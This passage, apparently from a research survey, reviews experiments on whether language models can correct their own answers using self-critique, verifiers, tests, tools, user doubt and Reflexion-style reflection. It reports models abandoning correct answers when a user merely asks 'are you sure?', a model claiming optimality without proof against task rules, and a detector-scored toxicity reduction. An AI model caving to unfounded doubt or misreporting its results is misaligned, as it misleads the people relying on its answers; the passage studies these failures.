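More able models are probably better at both judging and repairing their own answers, but the evidence comes from comparing models that also differ in other ways. With the same method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68.0% to 89.5% on Blocksworld and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%, while the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve. Llama 2 lost far more accuracy than GPT-4-Turbo in the 2023 experiments. But a more able model has fewer mistakes to repair, which may be why Gemini Pro's gains were small on most of Stav and colleagues' benchmarks.

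Li and colleagues varied how many of the ten candidate answers were wrong, to test whether the effect of critiques depends on how much room there is to improve. They mixed in answers to slightly altered versions of HotpotQA questions, so that the model sometimes saw mostly wrong candidates even for an easy question. Critiques helped when the share of right candidates was below about 20% for easy questions, 30% for medium ones and 50% for hard ones, and hurt when it was higher. This is partly arithmetic, since revision can't lower accuracy when every candidate is wrong, but arithmetic alone doesn't explain why the threshold depends on difficulty.

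Having more wrong answers to fix helps only if the model can fix them. Across the BBEH sub-tasks, the correlation between first-answer accuracy and the gain was just 0.05. When a model can fix mistakes, its starting accuracy can determine whether the fixes are worthwhile. Tie and colleagues measured how Claude 3.5 Sonnet revised answers from several models using Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes and answers questions to check a draft. On GPQA, it fixed 31.6% of wrong answers and made 8.1% of right ones wrong. On HotpotQA, it did better on both counts, at 52.1% and 6.7%. If those rates also held for Claude's own first answers, which were 32.3% right on GPQA and 88.3% right on HotpotQA, the accuracy formula gives a gain of 18.8 points on GPQA and only 0.2 on HotpotQA.

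## Why feedback from outside the model matters

After the failures of 2023 and 2024, many researchers concluded that a model can correct its answers only if it gets outside information about whether they are right. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. Revision raises accuracy only if it replaces wrong answers more selectively than right ones.
2. To do that, the revision step needs a signal that is correlated with correctness.
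3. A model's own judgement tends to share the errors of its answer, so it is a poor source of that signal.
4. The signal must therefore come from outside the model.

The argument is right that revision needs a signal, but too strong in claiming that the signal must come from outside the model. Outside feedback is the most dependable source but not the only one, and some outside feedback is worse than none.

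### Why revision has to be selective

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a particular question correctly, and a revision step sometimes discards its answer and samples a fresh one. Let d_wrong be the chance that the step discards a wrong answer, and d_right the chance that it discards a right one. The expected change in accuracy is then

(1 − p) · d_wrong · p − p · d_right · (1 − p) = p(1 − p)(d_wrong − d_right)

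If a self-correction step discards right and wrong answers at the same rate, accuracy stays the same however many it discards. Accuracy rises only if the step discards wrong answers at a higher rate, which means its decisions are correlated with correctness. So, almost by definition, the step needs a signal about which answers are correct to improve accuracy.

The calculation assumes that the replacement answer is as likely to be right as the first. That may not have been true on BBEH, where only the revision prompt allowed step-by-step thinking. If the second attempt is better, accuracy can rise even if the model doesn't judge its first answer.

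A revised answer can also be worse than a fresh sample. When a model changes its answer to a multiple-choice question, it picks a different option, so replacing a right answer always produces a wrong one. Revision then needs a much stronger signal of which answers are wrong to avoid lowering accuracy.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) reports the most thorough early test of whether a model's own judgement can supply the feedback signal. The researchers tested GPT-4 on 100 problems from each of four domains. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it assigns colours to the points of a network so that no two connected points match. The other two domains were Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, a version of Blocksworld with misleading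 names.

All four have a sound verifier, a program that never accepts a wrong solution or rejects a right one. In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 wrote a solution, judged it in a separate prompt and tried again if it rejected the solution, for up to 15 rounds. The prompt for each new attempt included all earlier solutions and feedback.

Stechly and colleagues then replaced GPT-4's judgement with the sound verifier and varied how much detail its feedback gave. Finally, they removed the feedback and the history, and sent GPT-4 the original prompt repeatedly until the verifier accepted an answer.

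| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Self-critique | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Verifier gives yes or no | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Verifier names the first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Verifier names all errors | not tested | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| 15 plain samples, checked by verifier | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
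| 25 plain samples, checked by verifier | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
| Majority vote over 15 samples | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

Graph colouring shows how self-critique can make results worse. When GPT-4 critiqued its own colourings in a loop, it discarded correct ones and usually ended with a wrong one. In a separate test of 500 colourings, it rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones (95.8%) and 93.5% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished correct colourings from wrong ones. Its judgements were right 72.4% of the time, but a critic that rejected everything would have scored 76.4%.

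GPT-4's explanations were no better. A typical critique wrongly described two points of the same colour as connected. In 72 of the 100 correct colourings it reviewed, GPT-4 cited a connection that did not exist.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes the usual concern about self-critique. A critic with the same blind spots as the writer will miss the writer's errors, and it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. GPT-4 failed in a different way on graph colouring, where it mostly saw errors that did not exist. A model's judgement can therefore be useless even when it doesn't repeat the mistake in the answer.

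Much of the verifier's benefit comes from recognising a right answer. In graph colouring, 15 plain samples with no feedback did slightly better than 15 rounds with feedback. Sampling also has limits. If every graph had the same 16% chance of being solved on each attempt, 15 attempts would solve 93% of them, but GPT-4 solved only 40%, probably because most of the remaining graphs were too hard for it.

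Stechly and colleagues concluded from these results that the content of feedback matters much less than earlier researchers had claimed. This is fair for three of the domains, where naming the first error changed the score by no more than two problems out of 100. But it understates the result in Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, well above the 72% from 25 plain samples. The difference may arise because a plan has an order, so the first faulty action shows the model where to start repairing it, whereas recolouring one point in a network can easily create a conflict somewhere else.

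### Must the signal come from outside?

Another experiment in the same paper weakens the argument. When Stechly and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check each solution step by step before giving a verdict, the accuracy of its judgements in Game of 24 rose from 87.0% to 98.8%. The self-critique loop's accuracy rose from 3% to 32%, close to the 38% it reached with the verifier and above the 28% from 15 plain samples. This improvement required no feedback from outside the model, although checking took 17 times as many output tokens.

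With the same instruction, GPT-4 rejected fewer correct graph colourings, 60.2% instead of 95.8%, but the loop solved no colouring problems. This is probably because the critic's mistakes add up over the rounds, since accepting a wrong answer once ends the loop. With step-by-step checking, GPT-4 accepted 10.7% of wrong colourings but only 0.2% of wrong Game of 24 solutions. If each check were independent, the chance of accepting at least one of 15 wrong answers would be 82% for colouring and 3% for Game of 24.

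More recent work also contradicts the claim that the signal for correction must come from outside the model. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro could correct many of its own Blocksworld plans when given a detailed checking procedure. Zhang obtained a useful signal from a classifier that used features of the model's first answer, although training the classifier required known answers.

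Training can also build outside feedback into the model. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that large-scale fine-tuning makes self-correction possible, but many of the methods they surveyed used more than 100,000 examples of feedback, often written by people or stronger models. In such cases, information about correctness still comes from outside the model, but during training rather than when the model reviews its answer.

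### The LLM-Modulo proposal

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, who also ran the GPT-4 experiments, went further in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), arguing that language models can neither plan nor verify plans by themselves. They thought models retrieve approximate answers from their training data, so checking an answer would be no easier for a model than producing one, even if checking requires less computation in theory.

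They proposed a division of labour called LLM-Modulo:

1. The model proposes a plan.
2. Software, often with the model's help, converts the plan into the formats that a set of critics can read.
3. Hard critics check requirements such as preconditions, timing and budget. Soft critics judge style and preferences, and may themselves be language models.
4. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the model proposes another plan.
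5. The loop ends when all the hard critics accept the plan or the number of rounds runs out.

People help write the formal description of the task and clarify what the user wants, but they do not prompt the model in each round. Kambhampati and colleagues wanted to avoid that partly because a person may unintentionally steer the model to the right answer.

GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld problems and 70% of package-delivery problems within 15 rounds when the plan checker VAL served as the critic. It solved only about 10% of Mystery Blocksworld problems, for which it seldom proposed a workable plan. The best existing methods produced acceptable plans only 0.7% of the time on a travel-planning test with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Automated critics raised performance to about six times the baseline within ten rounds.

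VAL guarantees only that a plan is correct according to the formal description it uses, so a plan it accepts can still fail in the real world if that description leaves out a rule. A task with a complete formal description may not need a language model, because a conventional planning program could solve it directly. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that such a program can be orders of magnitude more efficient. They base their case for LLM-Modulo on tasks like travel planning, where only some of the requirements are formal.

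Their claim about what models cannot do has held up less well than their design. Gemini's results on Blocksworld count against the claim, as does *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025), which reports that its prompting method can beat earlier systems with external verifiers. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) still describes the planning abilities of language models as contested. But a developer who needs a guarantee has a good reason to use a verifier even if the model is usually right.

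### What each kind of feedback reveals

Kinds of outside feedback differ in how much they reveal about whether an answer is right. From most to least, they are roughly:

| Feedback | What it reveals | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle label | Whether the answer matches the known one | It is rarely available in real use, and a strict match can reject a right answer |
| Sound verifier | Whether the solution meets a formal specification | The specification may leave out something the user needs |
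| Incomplete tests | Whether the solution works in the cases tested | A wrong solution can pass |
| Tool output or retrieved documents | Evidence about part of the answer | The evidence may be false, irrelevant or silent about the actual error |
| Another model's opinion | A judgement by a model that may know more | The second model may make the same mistake or invent a new one |
| A user's doubt | That someone has questioned the answer | The person may have no reason to think it is wrong |

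The order is approximate because the quality of each source varies. For example, a document that contains the answer is more useful than a weak test, and an expert's doubt may be more informative than either.

Even exact feedback does not guarantee that a model will succeed. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on writing texts that met precise requirements, such as an exact number of words. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, including how many words to add or remove. The models could revise up to eight times. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

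Models differ in how well they follow corrections, even when they start from the same drafts. When Jiang and colleagues gave models identical drafts to revise to an exact length, Llama 3.1 8B finished between 42.5 and 77.1 points ahead of three other models. Larger models did not always follow the corrections better. Qwen3 32B sometimes removed too many words when asked to shorten a text, and added too few when asked to lengthen one. *Feedback Friction*, an earlier paper that Jiang and colleagues cite, found that models kept wrong answers despite critiques based on the right ones.

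GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 averaged 99.0% on these tasks. Simple requirements and exact feedback may now be enough for the strongest models, but many smaller ones have trouble turning correct feedback into a correct edit.

### Tests and code repair

Programmers seldom have a sound verifier, but they often have tests. A correct program passes a correct set of tests, but some incorrect programs may pass too, as with the patch that moves Django's cutoff to 50.

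Retrying does not remove this weakness. Suppose a harness samples programs until one passes, each program is right with probability p, and the tests also accept a share f of the wrong ones. The accepted program is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If the tests accept every correct program and 10% of wrong ones, a passing program has a 71% chance of being correct on a task where the model's attempts are right 20% of the time, but only a 17% chance where they are right 2% of the time. Passing incomplete tests is therefore least reliable as a sign of correctness on the hardest tasks, where the model most needs help. More attempts raise the chance that some program passes, but they don't make a passing program more likely to be correct.

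An experiment with complete tests can help separate the effect of knowing that a program failed from the effect of explaining why. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) gave models programming problems and ran their programs on the full set of tests that defined success. When a program failed, the model received the error message, explained the fault and wrote a repair. The researchers compared this with sampling the same total number of programs from scratch and running the same tests.

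Whether repair beat plain sampling depended on how the attempts were split between new programs and repairs. On 300 problems randomly chosen from the APPS set, GPT-4 did 1.05 times as well as plain sampling when it wrote ten programs and repaired each one once. When it wrote two programs and attempted ten repairs of each, it did 0.97 times as well. A varied set of first attempts makes it more likely that one is close to a solution, while repeated repairs of a bad first attempt may never produce a working program. Repair helped more on harder problems, and GPT-3.5 gained up to 34% over plain sampling on competition problems.

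These comparisons favour repair because they count programs but leave out the extra text in its explanations. Olausson and colleagues also compared the methods by number of tokens and found the same overall trends.

"Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?" reports two experiments that kept the tests but replaced the model's explanations of why its code failed. In the first, GPT-3.5 solved more problems with explanations from GPT-4 than with its own, and more than it did by plain sampling at every budget. In the second, 16 programmers wrote explanations for 40 programs that GPT-4 had got wrong. GPT-4's repairs succeeded 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% with the programmers'. On competition problems, the rates were 3.7% and 14.7%.

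About 40% of GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate, compared with 9% of the programmers'. The programmers also sometimes wrote that they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did. The tests had already shown that each program was wrong, so the improvement came from better information about why it was wrong. This agrees with the Blocksworld result and is difficult to explain if only the pass-or-fail verdict matters.

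### Tools and retrieved documents

A search engine or code interpreter usually supplies evidence that a model must interpret to judge whether its answer is right. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such evidence was enough for a model to correct its answers. For factual questions, the model wrote search queries about its answer, read short extracts from the web pages and revised the answer, for up to three rounds. For maths problems, it wrote a program and received the result or an error message from a Python interpreter.

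They also ran the procedure without tools, to see how much came from reviewing the answer alone. The scores for ChatGPT were:

| Test | First answer | Review without tools | Review with tools | Review with tools and oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (factual questions) | 51.8% | 55.2% | 62.0% | 69.6% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.1% | 80.9% |
| HotpotQA (several facts combined) | 32.7% | 33.1% | 40.3% | 44.3% |
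| GSM8K (word problems) | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% | 83.9% |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 82.0% | 82.0% | 83.3% | 89.0% |
| TabMWP (problems about tables) | 75.0% | 87.0% | 89.0% | 94.0% |

Search clearly helped on AmbigNQ and HotpotQA, where the model may not have known the answer. On the maths tests, the interpreter added at most two points to ChatGPT's gain from review alone. Gou and colleagues describe outside feedback as crucial, but the maths results give little support for that.

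The accuracy of an older model, text-davinci-003, fell from 84.0% to 80.7% on SVAMP both with and without the interpreter. An interpreter reports an error if a program crashes, but a program that adds two numbers instead of subtracting them runs normally and returns a wrong answer. The output is accurate for the program that ran, but the model can't determine from it which calculation the problem required.

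Part of the gain from reviewing with search could come from information the model could have used in its first answer. Gou and colleagues tested this with ReAct, a method in which the model searches before answering. On HotpotQA, ReAct scored 39.1%, almost as high as reviewing with search. On AmbigNQ, it scored 52.0%, compared with 62.0% for reviewing with search. Searching for evidence about a particular answer can therefore find information that an earlier search missed.

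The column with oracle labels shows how much accuracy the model lost by revising answers that were already right. ChatGPT scored an average of 3.3 points higher across the three question sets when it revised its wrong answers using search results than when known answers were used to select the best of several fresh attempts, so the search results helped more than just knowing that an answer was wrong.

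In a third task, Gou and colleagues used a toxicity detector to help models write less offensive text. The share of prompts for which ChatGPT produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts fell from 19.2% to 4.0%. But the same detector gave the feedback and scored the results, so the experiment shows that ChatGPT could lower the detector's toxicity scores, but not that people would find the text less offensive.

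Tools can also be wrong, and models respond differently to different kinds of tool error. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to find security flaws in C and C++ functions. The functions came in pairs, one with a real flaw and the other its repaired version. The models also saw notes from an analysis program. Some notes were true, some listed a missing safety check as present, and others listed an existing check as missing.

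True notes changed accuracy by two points, which could be chance. Notes that falsely reassured the model reduced its detection of real flaws by up to 19 points. Notes that falsely warned of a missing check never significantly lowered accuracy, and often raised it, because the model looked for the check and found it. An agent may therefore investigate a warning but accept a report that everything is fine.

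It helped to check each note against the code in a separate call, then show the models in a prompt which notes were false. On 300 new pairs, this recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model when the notes contained false reassurance. For another model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help.

Retrieved text carries a similar risk when the model can't check it. Liu and Gao cite *ClashEval*, in which models gave up their own correct answer for an incorrect retrieved one in more than 60% of cases. The models did so less often when the retrieved answer was implausible.

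### Opinions and doubt

When no suitable tool exists, a harness can ask another model for feedback. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) notes that trained critics can cover more kinds of task than tools, but depend on the quality and coverage of their training data. A separate critic can help even when tools are available. In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a study of a business agent, a program checked spreadsheets by recalculating them. The results suggested that, even with this check, the model was worse at evaluating its own work than an independent observer.

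A user's doubt may contain no information about the answer. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues studied this in the FlipFlop experiment (*Are You Sure?*, 2023). Ten models answered classification questions from seven tasks, and a simulated user then challenged every answer, right or wrong. Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 points.

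The wording of the challenge made a large difference. "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9, and a claim that a teacher had called the answer wrong lowered it by 22.8. None of these challenges gave a reason or depended on whether the answer was correct.

All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so they had some signal about correctness, but it was too weak. GPT-4 started with 88.4% of its answers right, then changed 10.4% of those and 30.3% of its wrong answers. Because it had nearly eight right answers for every wrong one, it would have lost more right answers than it gained even if every wrong answer it changed had become right. Its accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

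A real user's doubt can be informative, because people may be more likely to object when they have noticed a mistake. A model trained never to change its answer would ignore even these objections. Laban and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on synthetic conversations in which a user questions the model's answer, and this reduced the accuracy it lost when challenged by 60%.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found a similar weakness in the newer models Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Choosing an answer made the models more confident in it and less likely to change it. Yet they gave much more weight to advice against their answer than to advice that supported it. The same model can therefore change its answers too rarely when it reviews its work alone and too readily when someone disagrees. *Certainty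 robustness* (2026) proposes a benchmark for this problem that counts both the right answers a model abandons and the wrong answers it corrects when asked "Are you sure?".

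## Reflection across attempts: does learning from failure beat trying again?

Reflection is worth the extra computation only if an agent's notes on a failed attempt make the next attempt better than a plain retry. Reflexion, the method that made the idea popular, did well in its original tests in 2023. Later comparisons with plain retries have given mixed results, and the gains seem to depend on whether the notes identify why the attempt failed.

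### How Reflexion works

Shinn and colleagues divide the work among an actor, an evaluator and a reflection writer:

1. The actor, a language model, attempts the task and produces a trajectory.
2. The evaluator scores the trajectory. The score may be as simple as pass or fail, and the evaluator may be a model, a set of tests or a fixed rule.
3. If the trial failed, the reflection writer, also a language model, reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections. It then writes a diagnosis and some advice.
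4. The harness stores this text in memory, which holds only the last one to three reflections so that the prompt stays short.
5. The harness resets the environment, and the actor tries again with the stored reflections in its prompt.

The loop ends when the evaluator accepts a trial or the trials run out. The models' parameters never change, so the agent learns only through the text in its prompt.

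One of their examples comes from AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. The agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It takes a mug from desk 1, which also holds a lamp, but then goes to desk 2 and tries to use a lamp that isn't there. In its reflection, the agent attributes the failure to taking the mug before finding the lamp, and notes that the lamp is on desk 1. It succeeds on the next trial, even though it again takes the mug first. The useful part of the reflection was therefore probably the lamp's location, not the diagnosis.

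### The 2023 results and their success signals

Reflexion needs a signal that a trial has failed, and Shinn and colleagues used a different signal for each kind of task. They ran the AlfWorld trials with GPT-3, and the HotPotQA and programming scores below are for GPT-4.

| Task | What signalled failure | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld, 134 household tasks | A fixed rule: the agent kept repeating an action with the same result, or took more than 30 actions | about 75% | 97% |
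| HotPotQA, 100 questions, with search | A comparison with the known answer | 39% | 51% |
| HumanEval, Python problems | Up to six tests that the model wrote itself | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| MBPP, Python problems | The same | 80.1% | 77.1% |

The AlfWorld result is the strongest of the four. Its rule for detecting failure needs no answer key, and the comparison agent also got a fresh trial whenever the rule detected one. Without reflection, the agent stopped improving after six or seven trials, while Reflexion kept solving new tasks over 12 trials.

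On HotPotQA, Reflexion was checked against the known answers and retried only the questions it had answered wrong, so it could not lose a right answer. The comparison agents could retry too, but they never solved a question they had failed the first time. Plain retries usually help more than that. When Bai and colleagues repeated the HotPotQA test with GPT-4o-mini, retries without memory raised accuracy from 36% to 50% over five trials.

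On programming tasks, the baseline made a single attempt, so Reflexion's gain on HumanEval includes the benefit of extra tries. Reflexion lowered the score on MBPP because the tests the agent wrote for itself were less reliable on that benchmark. The agent stopped as soon as its program passed those tests, but passing programs were still wrong 16.3% of the time on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

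A smaller experiment measured the effects of testing and reflection separately. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt. It also solved 60% when it could run its tests and retry without writing a reflection, 52% when it reflected without tests, and 68% with both. The last two results each differ from the single-attempt score by four problems, but the drop without tests fits the wider finding that a model without a failure signal tends to make correct answers wrong.

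### Is it enough to know that the answer was wrong?

A reflection also reveals that the last attempt failed, and that knowledge might help by itself. Renze and Guven (2024), in *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, gave nine models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and let them retry only the ones they got wrong. One agent, called Retry, learned only that its earlier answer was wrong. Others also received written reflections of different kinds. GPT-4's accuracy was:

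| What GPT-4 received before the retry | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answers, no retry | 78.6% |
| Notice that it was wrong | 82.7% |
| General advice | 84.0% |
| Explanation of the error | 87.6% |
| Step-by-step solution | 92.5% |

Every model improved with the notice alone, but accuracy could not fall because the models never revised a right answer. GPT-4 fixed 41 of its 214 wrong answers this way, or 19%. A program that picked at random from the options not yet tried would fix 25% of questions with five options and 33% of those with four.

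The larger gains are even weaker evidence that an agent learns from its mistakes, because the models saw the correct answer when they wrote their reflections. Software then deleted the answer from the text, but Renze and Guven acknowledge that the explanations and solutions still leaked information about it. General advice probably leaked least, and it produced only 13 more correct answers out of 1,000 than the notice did.

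Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, tested the notice against a plain retry on 75 real bugs from Python projects. After each failed attempt, the harness reset the code and ran the agent again under different conditions. These are the shares of failures that the retries fixed:

| What the retry received | GPT-5.4 mini, 156 failures | GPT-5.4, 85 failures |
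|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the failed attempt | 28% | 48% |
| Notice of the failure | 31% | 41% |
| Notice and shortened transcript | 43% | 58% |
| Notice and a lesson the model wrote | 37% | 47% |

The notice had no significant effect on either model. Temperature may partly explain why this differs from Renze and Guven's result. They ran their models at temperature 0, where an unchanged prompt usually produces the same answer, so any added text could help by changing the output. Ye and colleagues used temperature 1, where even a plain retry could produce a different output.

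The written lessons did no better than the transcripts they summarised, and they required an extra call to the model. In the main study of GPT-5.4 mini, which covered 181 failures, lessons fixed 1.7 percentage points fewer of them than transcripts did, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.7 points fewer to 4.9 more. By contrast, Shinn and colleagues found in 2023 that adding a reflection scored 8 points higher on HotPotQA than adding only the last trajectory.

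The transcript seems to have helped mostly by getting the agent to edit the source code at all. In the main study, 31% of plain retries ended without any source code edits, compared with 14% of retries with the transcript. Among retries that edited the right file, success rates were almost the same (44% and 46%).

The same study shows how misleading a small sample can be. After 46 of the 75 bugs, retries with the transcript led plain retries by 18.6 points, a difference that looked highly significant. On the other 29 bugs, they did slightly worse than plain retries, and the final lead of 9.4 points was not significant. Much of the variation came from the failures themselves. Of the 181 failures, 63 were fixed by none of the five kinds of retry in the main study, and 17 were fixed by all five.

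### Reflexion against plain retries

VRL-Bench tests Reflexion more directly. Bai and colleagues ran three models on MiniWoB, which has short tasks on simple web pages, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a request. Every method started from the same first trial. If that trial failed, each method got up to five more, with the same limit on actions per trial.

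They also tested two newer methods, which they adapted to learn only from failures on the current task. Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites one sheet of notes after each failure, while ACE only adds entries to its notes. The share of tasks solved within six trials was:

| | Plain retry | Reflexion | Dynamic Cheatsheet | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 85.8% | 89.4% |
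| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 81.6% | 84.5% |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 51% | 46% | 59% |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39% | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50% | 46% | 39% | 45% |

Reflexion beat plain retries in four of the six settings and lost in two. Its 16-point gain with GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 8 to 25 points. The loss with GLM-4.7-FlashX is four tasks out of 100, so it's weak evidence that Reflexion hurts that model's performance. But all three methods did worse than plain retries in that setting.

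In 2023, Shinn and colleagues stopped their WebShop test of Reflexion after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections were unhelpful. They concluded that Reflexion could not solve tasks that need a lot of exploration. GPT-5.4 nano's gain on WebShop shows that this limit does not hold for every model.

Bai and colleagues gave each method the same number of trials, but not the same number of model calls or tokens. Reflexion uses extra calls to write its reflections, so a developer who pays by the token might get more than six plain retries for the price of six Reflexion trials.

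### How a wrong diagnosis can hold an agent back

A failed trajectory usually has more than one possible explanation. If an agent buys the wrong product, it may have picked the wrong item, missed an option on the right item or misread the request. A reflection usually contains only one of these explanations, which is added to the prompt for the next trial. If that explanation is wrong, the agent may spend the trial refining an approach that can't work. The model that writes the next reflection also reads the earlier one, so the mistake can persist. In one WebShop case that Bai and colleagues describe, the agent with reflections failed all six trials, while an agent that simply retried tried a different product and succeeded on its second trial.

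Some invented numbers illustrate how this can reverse an early lead. Suppose a fresh trial succeeds with probability p = 0.2. A reflection is right with probability q = 0.5, in which case each later trial succeeds with probability h = 0.5. If it is wrong, each later trial succeeds with probability w = 0.05. Assuming that the first diagnosis stays in the prompt, the chance of success within n more trials is

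with reflection: 1 − [q(1 − h)ⁿ + (1 − q)(1 − w)ⁿ]

with plain retries: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

After one more trial, reflection has a success rate of 27.5%, compared with 20% for trying again without it. After five, reflection has fallen behind, at 60% compared with 67%. By then, most tasks with a correct diagnosis of the failure have been solved, while those with a wrong diagnosis have hardly improved.

Bai and colleagues observed a similar pattern when they varied how often they showed GPT-4o-mini its reflections. The model wrote a reflection after each failure, but the harness showed it the stored reflections before each new trial only with a set probability. On HotPotQA, the agent that always saw its reflections led by one or two points in trials two to four, but finished at 49%, against 50% for the agent that never saw them. On AlfWorld, the agent that always saw its reflections reached 76.1%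 by the third trial and then stopped improving. The agent that saw them three-quarters of the time reached 81.3%, and the one that never saw them reached 74.6%.

These final differences are small enough to be chance, but the methods succeeded on different tasks. On AlfWorld, the agent that always saw reflections solved 15 tasks that the agent without them missed, and missed 13 that the other solved. Two runs of the same method would also differ somewhat in which tasks they solved, so not all of this variation is due to the reflections.

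The reflections did change what the agent did. On AlfWorld, it exactly repeated a failed sequence of actions in about 11% of later trials with reflections, compared with 38% without them. No exact repeat succeeded, but about four in five of the changed sequences also failed.

Summaries of failed attempts can misdiagnose the failure, as happened with the puzzle game Bolt Unscrew. The player frees boards by moving screws into a small number of empty holes, and the level becomes unsolvable once the holes are full. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LongPuzzleBench*, had GPT-5.6-Sol write summaries of 24 failed attempts. The model attributed all 24 failures to misplaced clicks or missing observations and never mentioned that the holes had run out. In 15 summaries, it told the agent to continue the failed attempt on its next try. None of the retries completed the level, whether the agent had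 a summary, the full record or no memory, so the experiment can't show whether the bad summaries made matters worse.

A lesson can also be too broad. The reflection prompt in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) requires the model to name the condition under which an action failed, because on the next attempt the agent may read "X does not work" as a ban on X everywhere. In the Django example, a note that changing the cutoff line does not work would keep the agent away from the line it has to fix. A more specific note, that a cutoff of 50 gives the wrong century for "60", would leave it free to edit that line.

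Retrying with notes in memory can help much more than retrying without them, but only if the notes are right. In *The Compliance Trap* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B solved 22.5% of 231 long tasks without memory, 25.1% when it could retry without memory, and 53.7% when it could retry with helpful memory.

Bai and colleagues' own method, VEX², is designed to limit the damage from a wrong diagnosis. After each failure, a model lists several approaches that fit the evidence, divides the remaining trials among them and chooses one for the next trial. In one case, the agent had selected the requested shade of a foundation, but the purchase failed. With five trials left, the model assigned three to a different product, two to rechecking the options on the current one and none to repeating the same purchase. On the next trial, the agent bought the requested shade of another product and succeeded.

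VEX² beat plain retries in all six settings, by 1.6 to 6.6 points on MiniWoB and 8 to 17 on WebShop. The two gains with GLM-4.7-FlashX could be due to chance. With GPT-5.4 nano, VEX² was only about one point ahead of Reflexion in each environment, so planning several routes added little where ordinary reflections already worked well.

### Feedback that names the defect

Reflection did better in a test where outside feedback often supplied the diagnosis. In *DecompGym*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) had 12 coding agents write programs for 81 optimisation problems of moderate size. Each program had to use a prescribed method that splits the problem into a main problem and smaller ones. To pass, it had to run within 60 seconds, satisfy the problem's constraints and come within 1% of the best possible result. A language model also had to confirm from the code that the program used the method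 properly.

If the first attempt failed, the agent could make up to nine more. In one condition, each retry started from the original task. In the other, before each retry, the model read the failed code, its output and the judge's explanation, then wrote advice. The next attempt received the advice and the failed code.

| | Fresh starts | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Retries that succeeded | 110 of 281 (39%) | 117 of 176 (66%) |
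| Failures fixed by the first retry | 67 of 119 (56%) | 94 of 119 (79%) |
| Failures fixed within ten attempts | 110 of 119 (92%) | 117 of 119 (98%) |

The first row exaggerates the advantage somewhat, because a problem that keeps failing adds many unsuccessful retries to the total. Reflection was ahead by 27 problems after one retry but by only seven after ten attempts, so it mostly helped solve problems sooner.

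The advantage depended on whether the feedback explained the failure. After the judge rejected a program's method and explained why, the next attempt with reflection passed every check in 41 of 44 cases. When a program failed only because its result was not good enough, the feedback gave no reason, and the next attempt succeeded in 25 of 64 cases. Similarly, in Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld experiments, naming the first error helped GPT-4 more than saying only whether its answer was correct.

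Much of reflection's lead comes from one model and one rule. Claude Sonnet 5 often labelled a solution optimal without proving it, which the task instructions prohibited. On one problem about cutting stock material into pieces, it found the best answer, 87 pieces of stock, but its program had compared only the cutting patterns it had generated. When the model started fresh each time, it repeated this mistake in all ten attempts. With the judge's explanation, it added the missing proof on the second attempt. If these unproven claims had counted as passes, reflection's lead after one retry would have been eight problems instead of 27.

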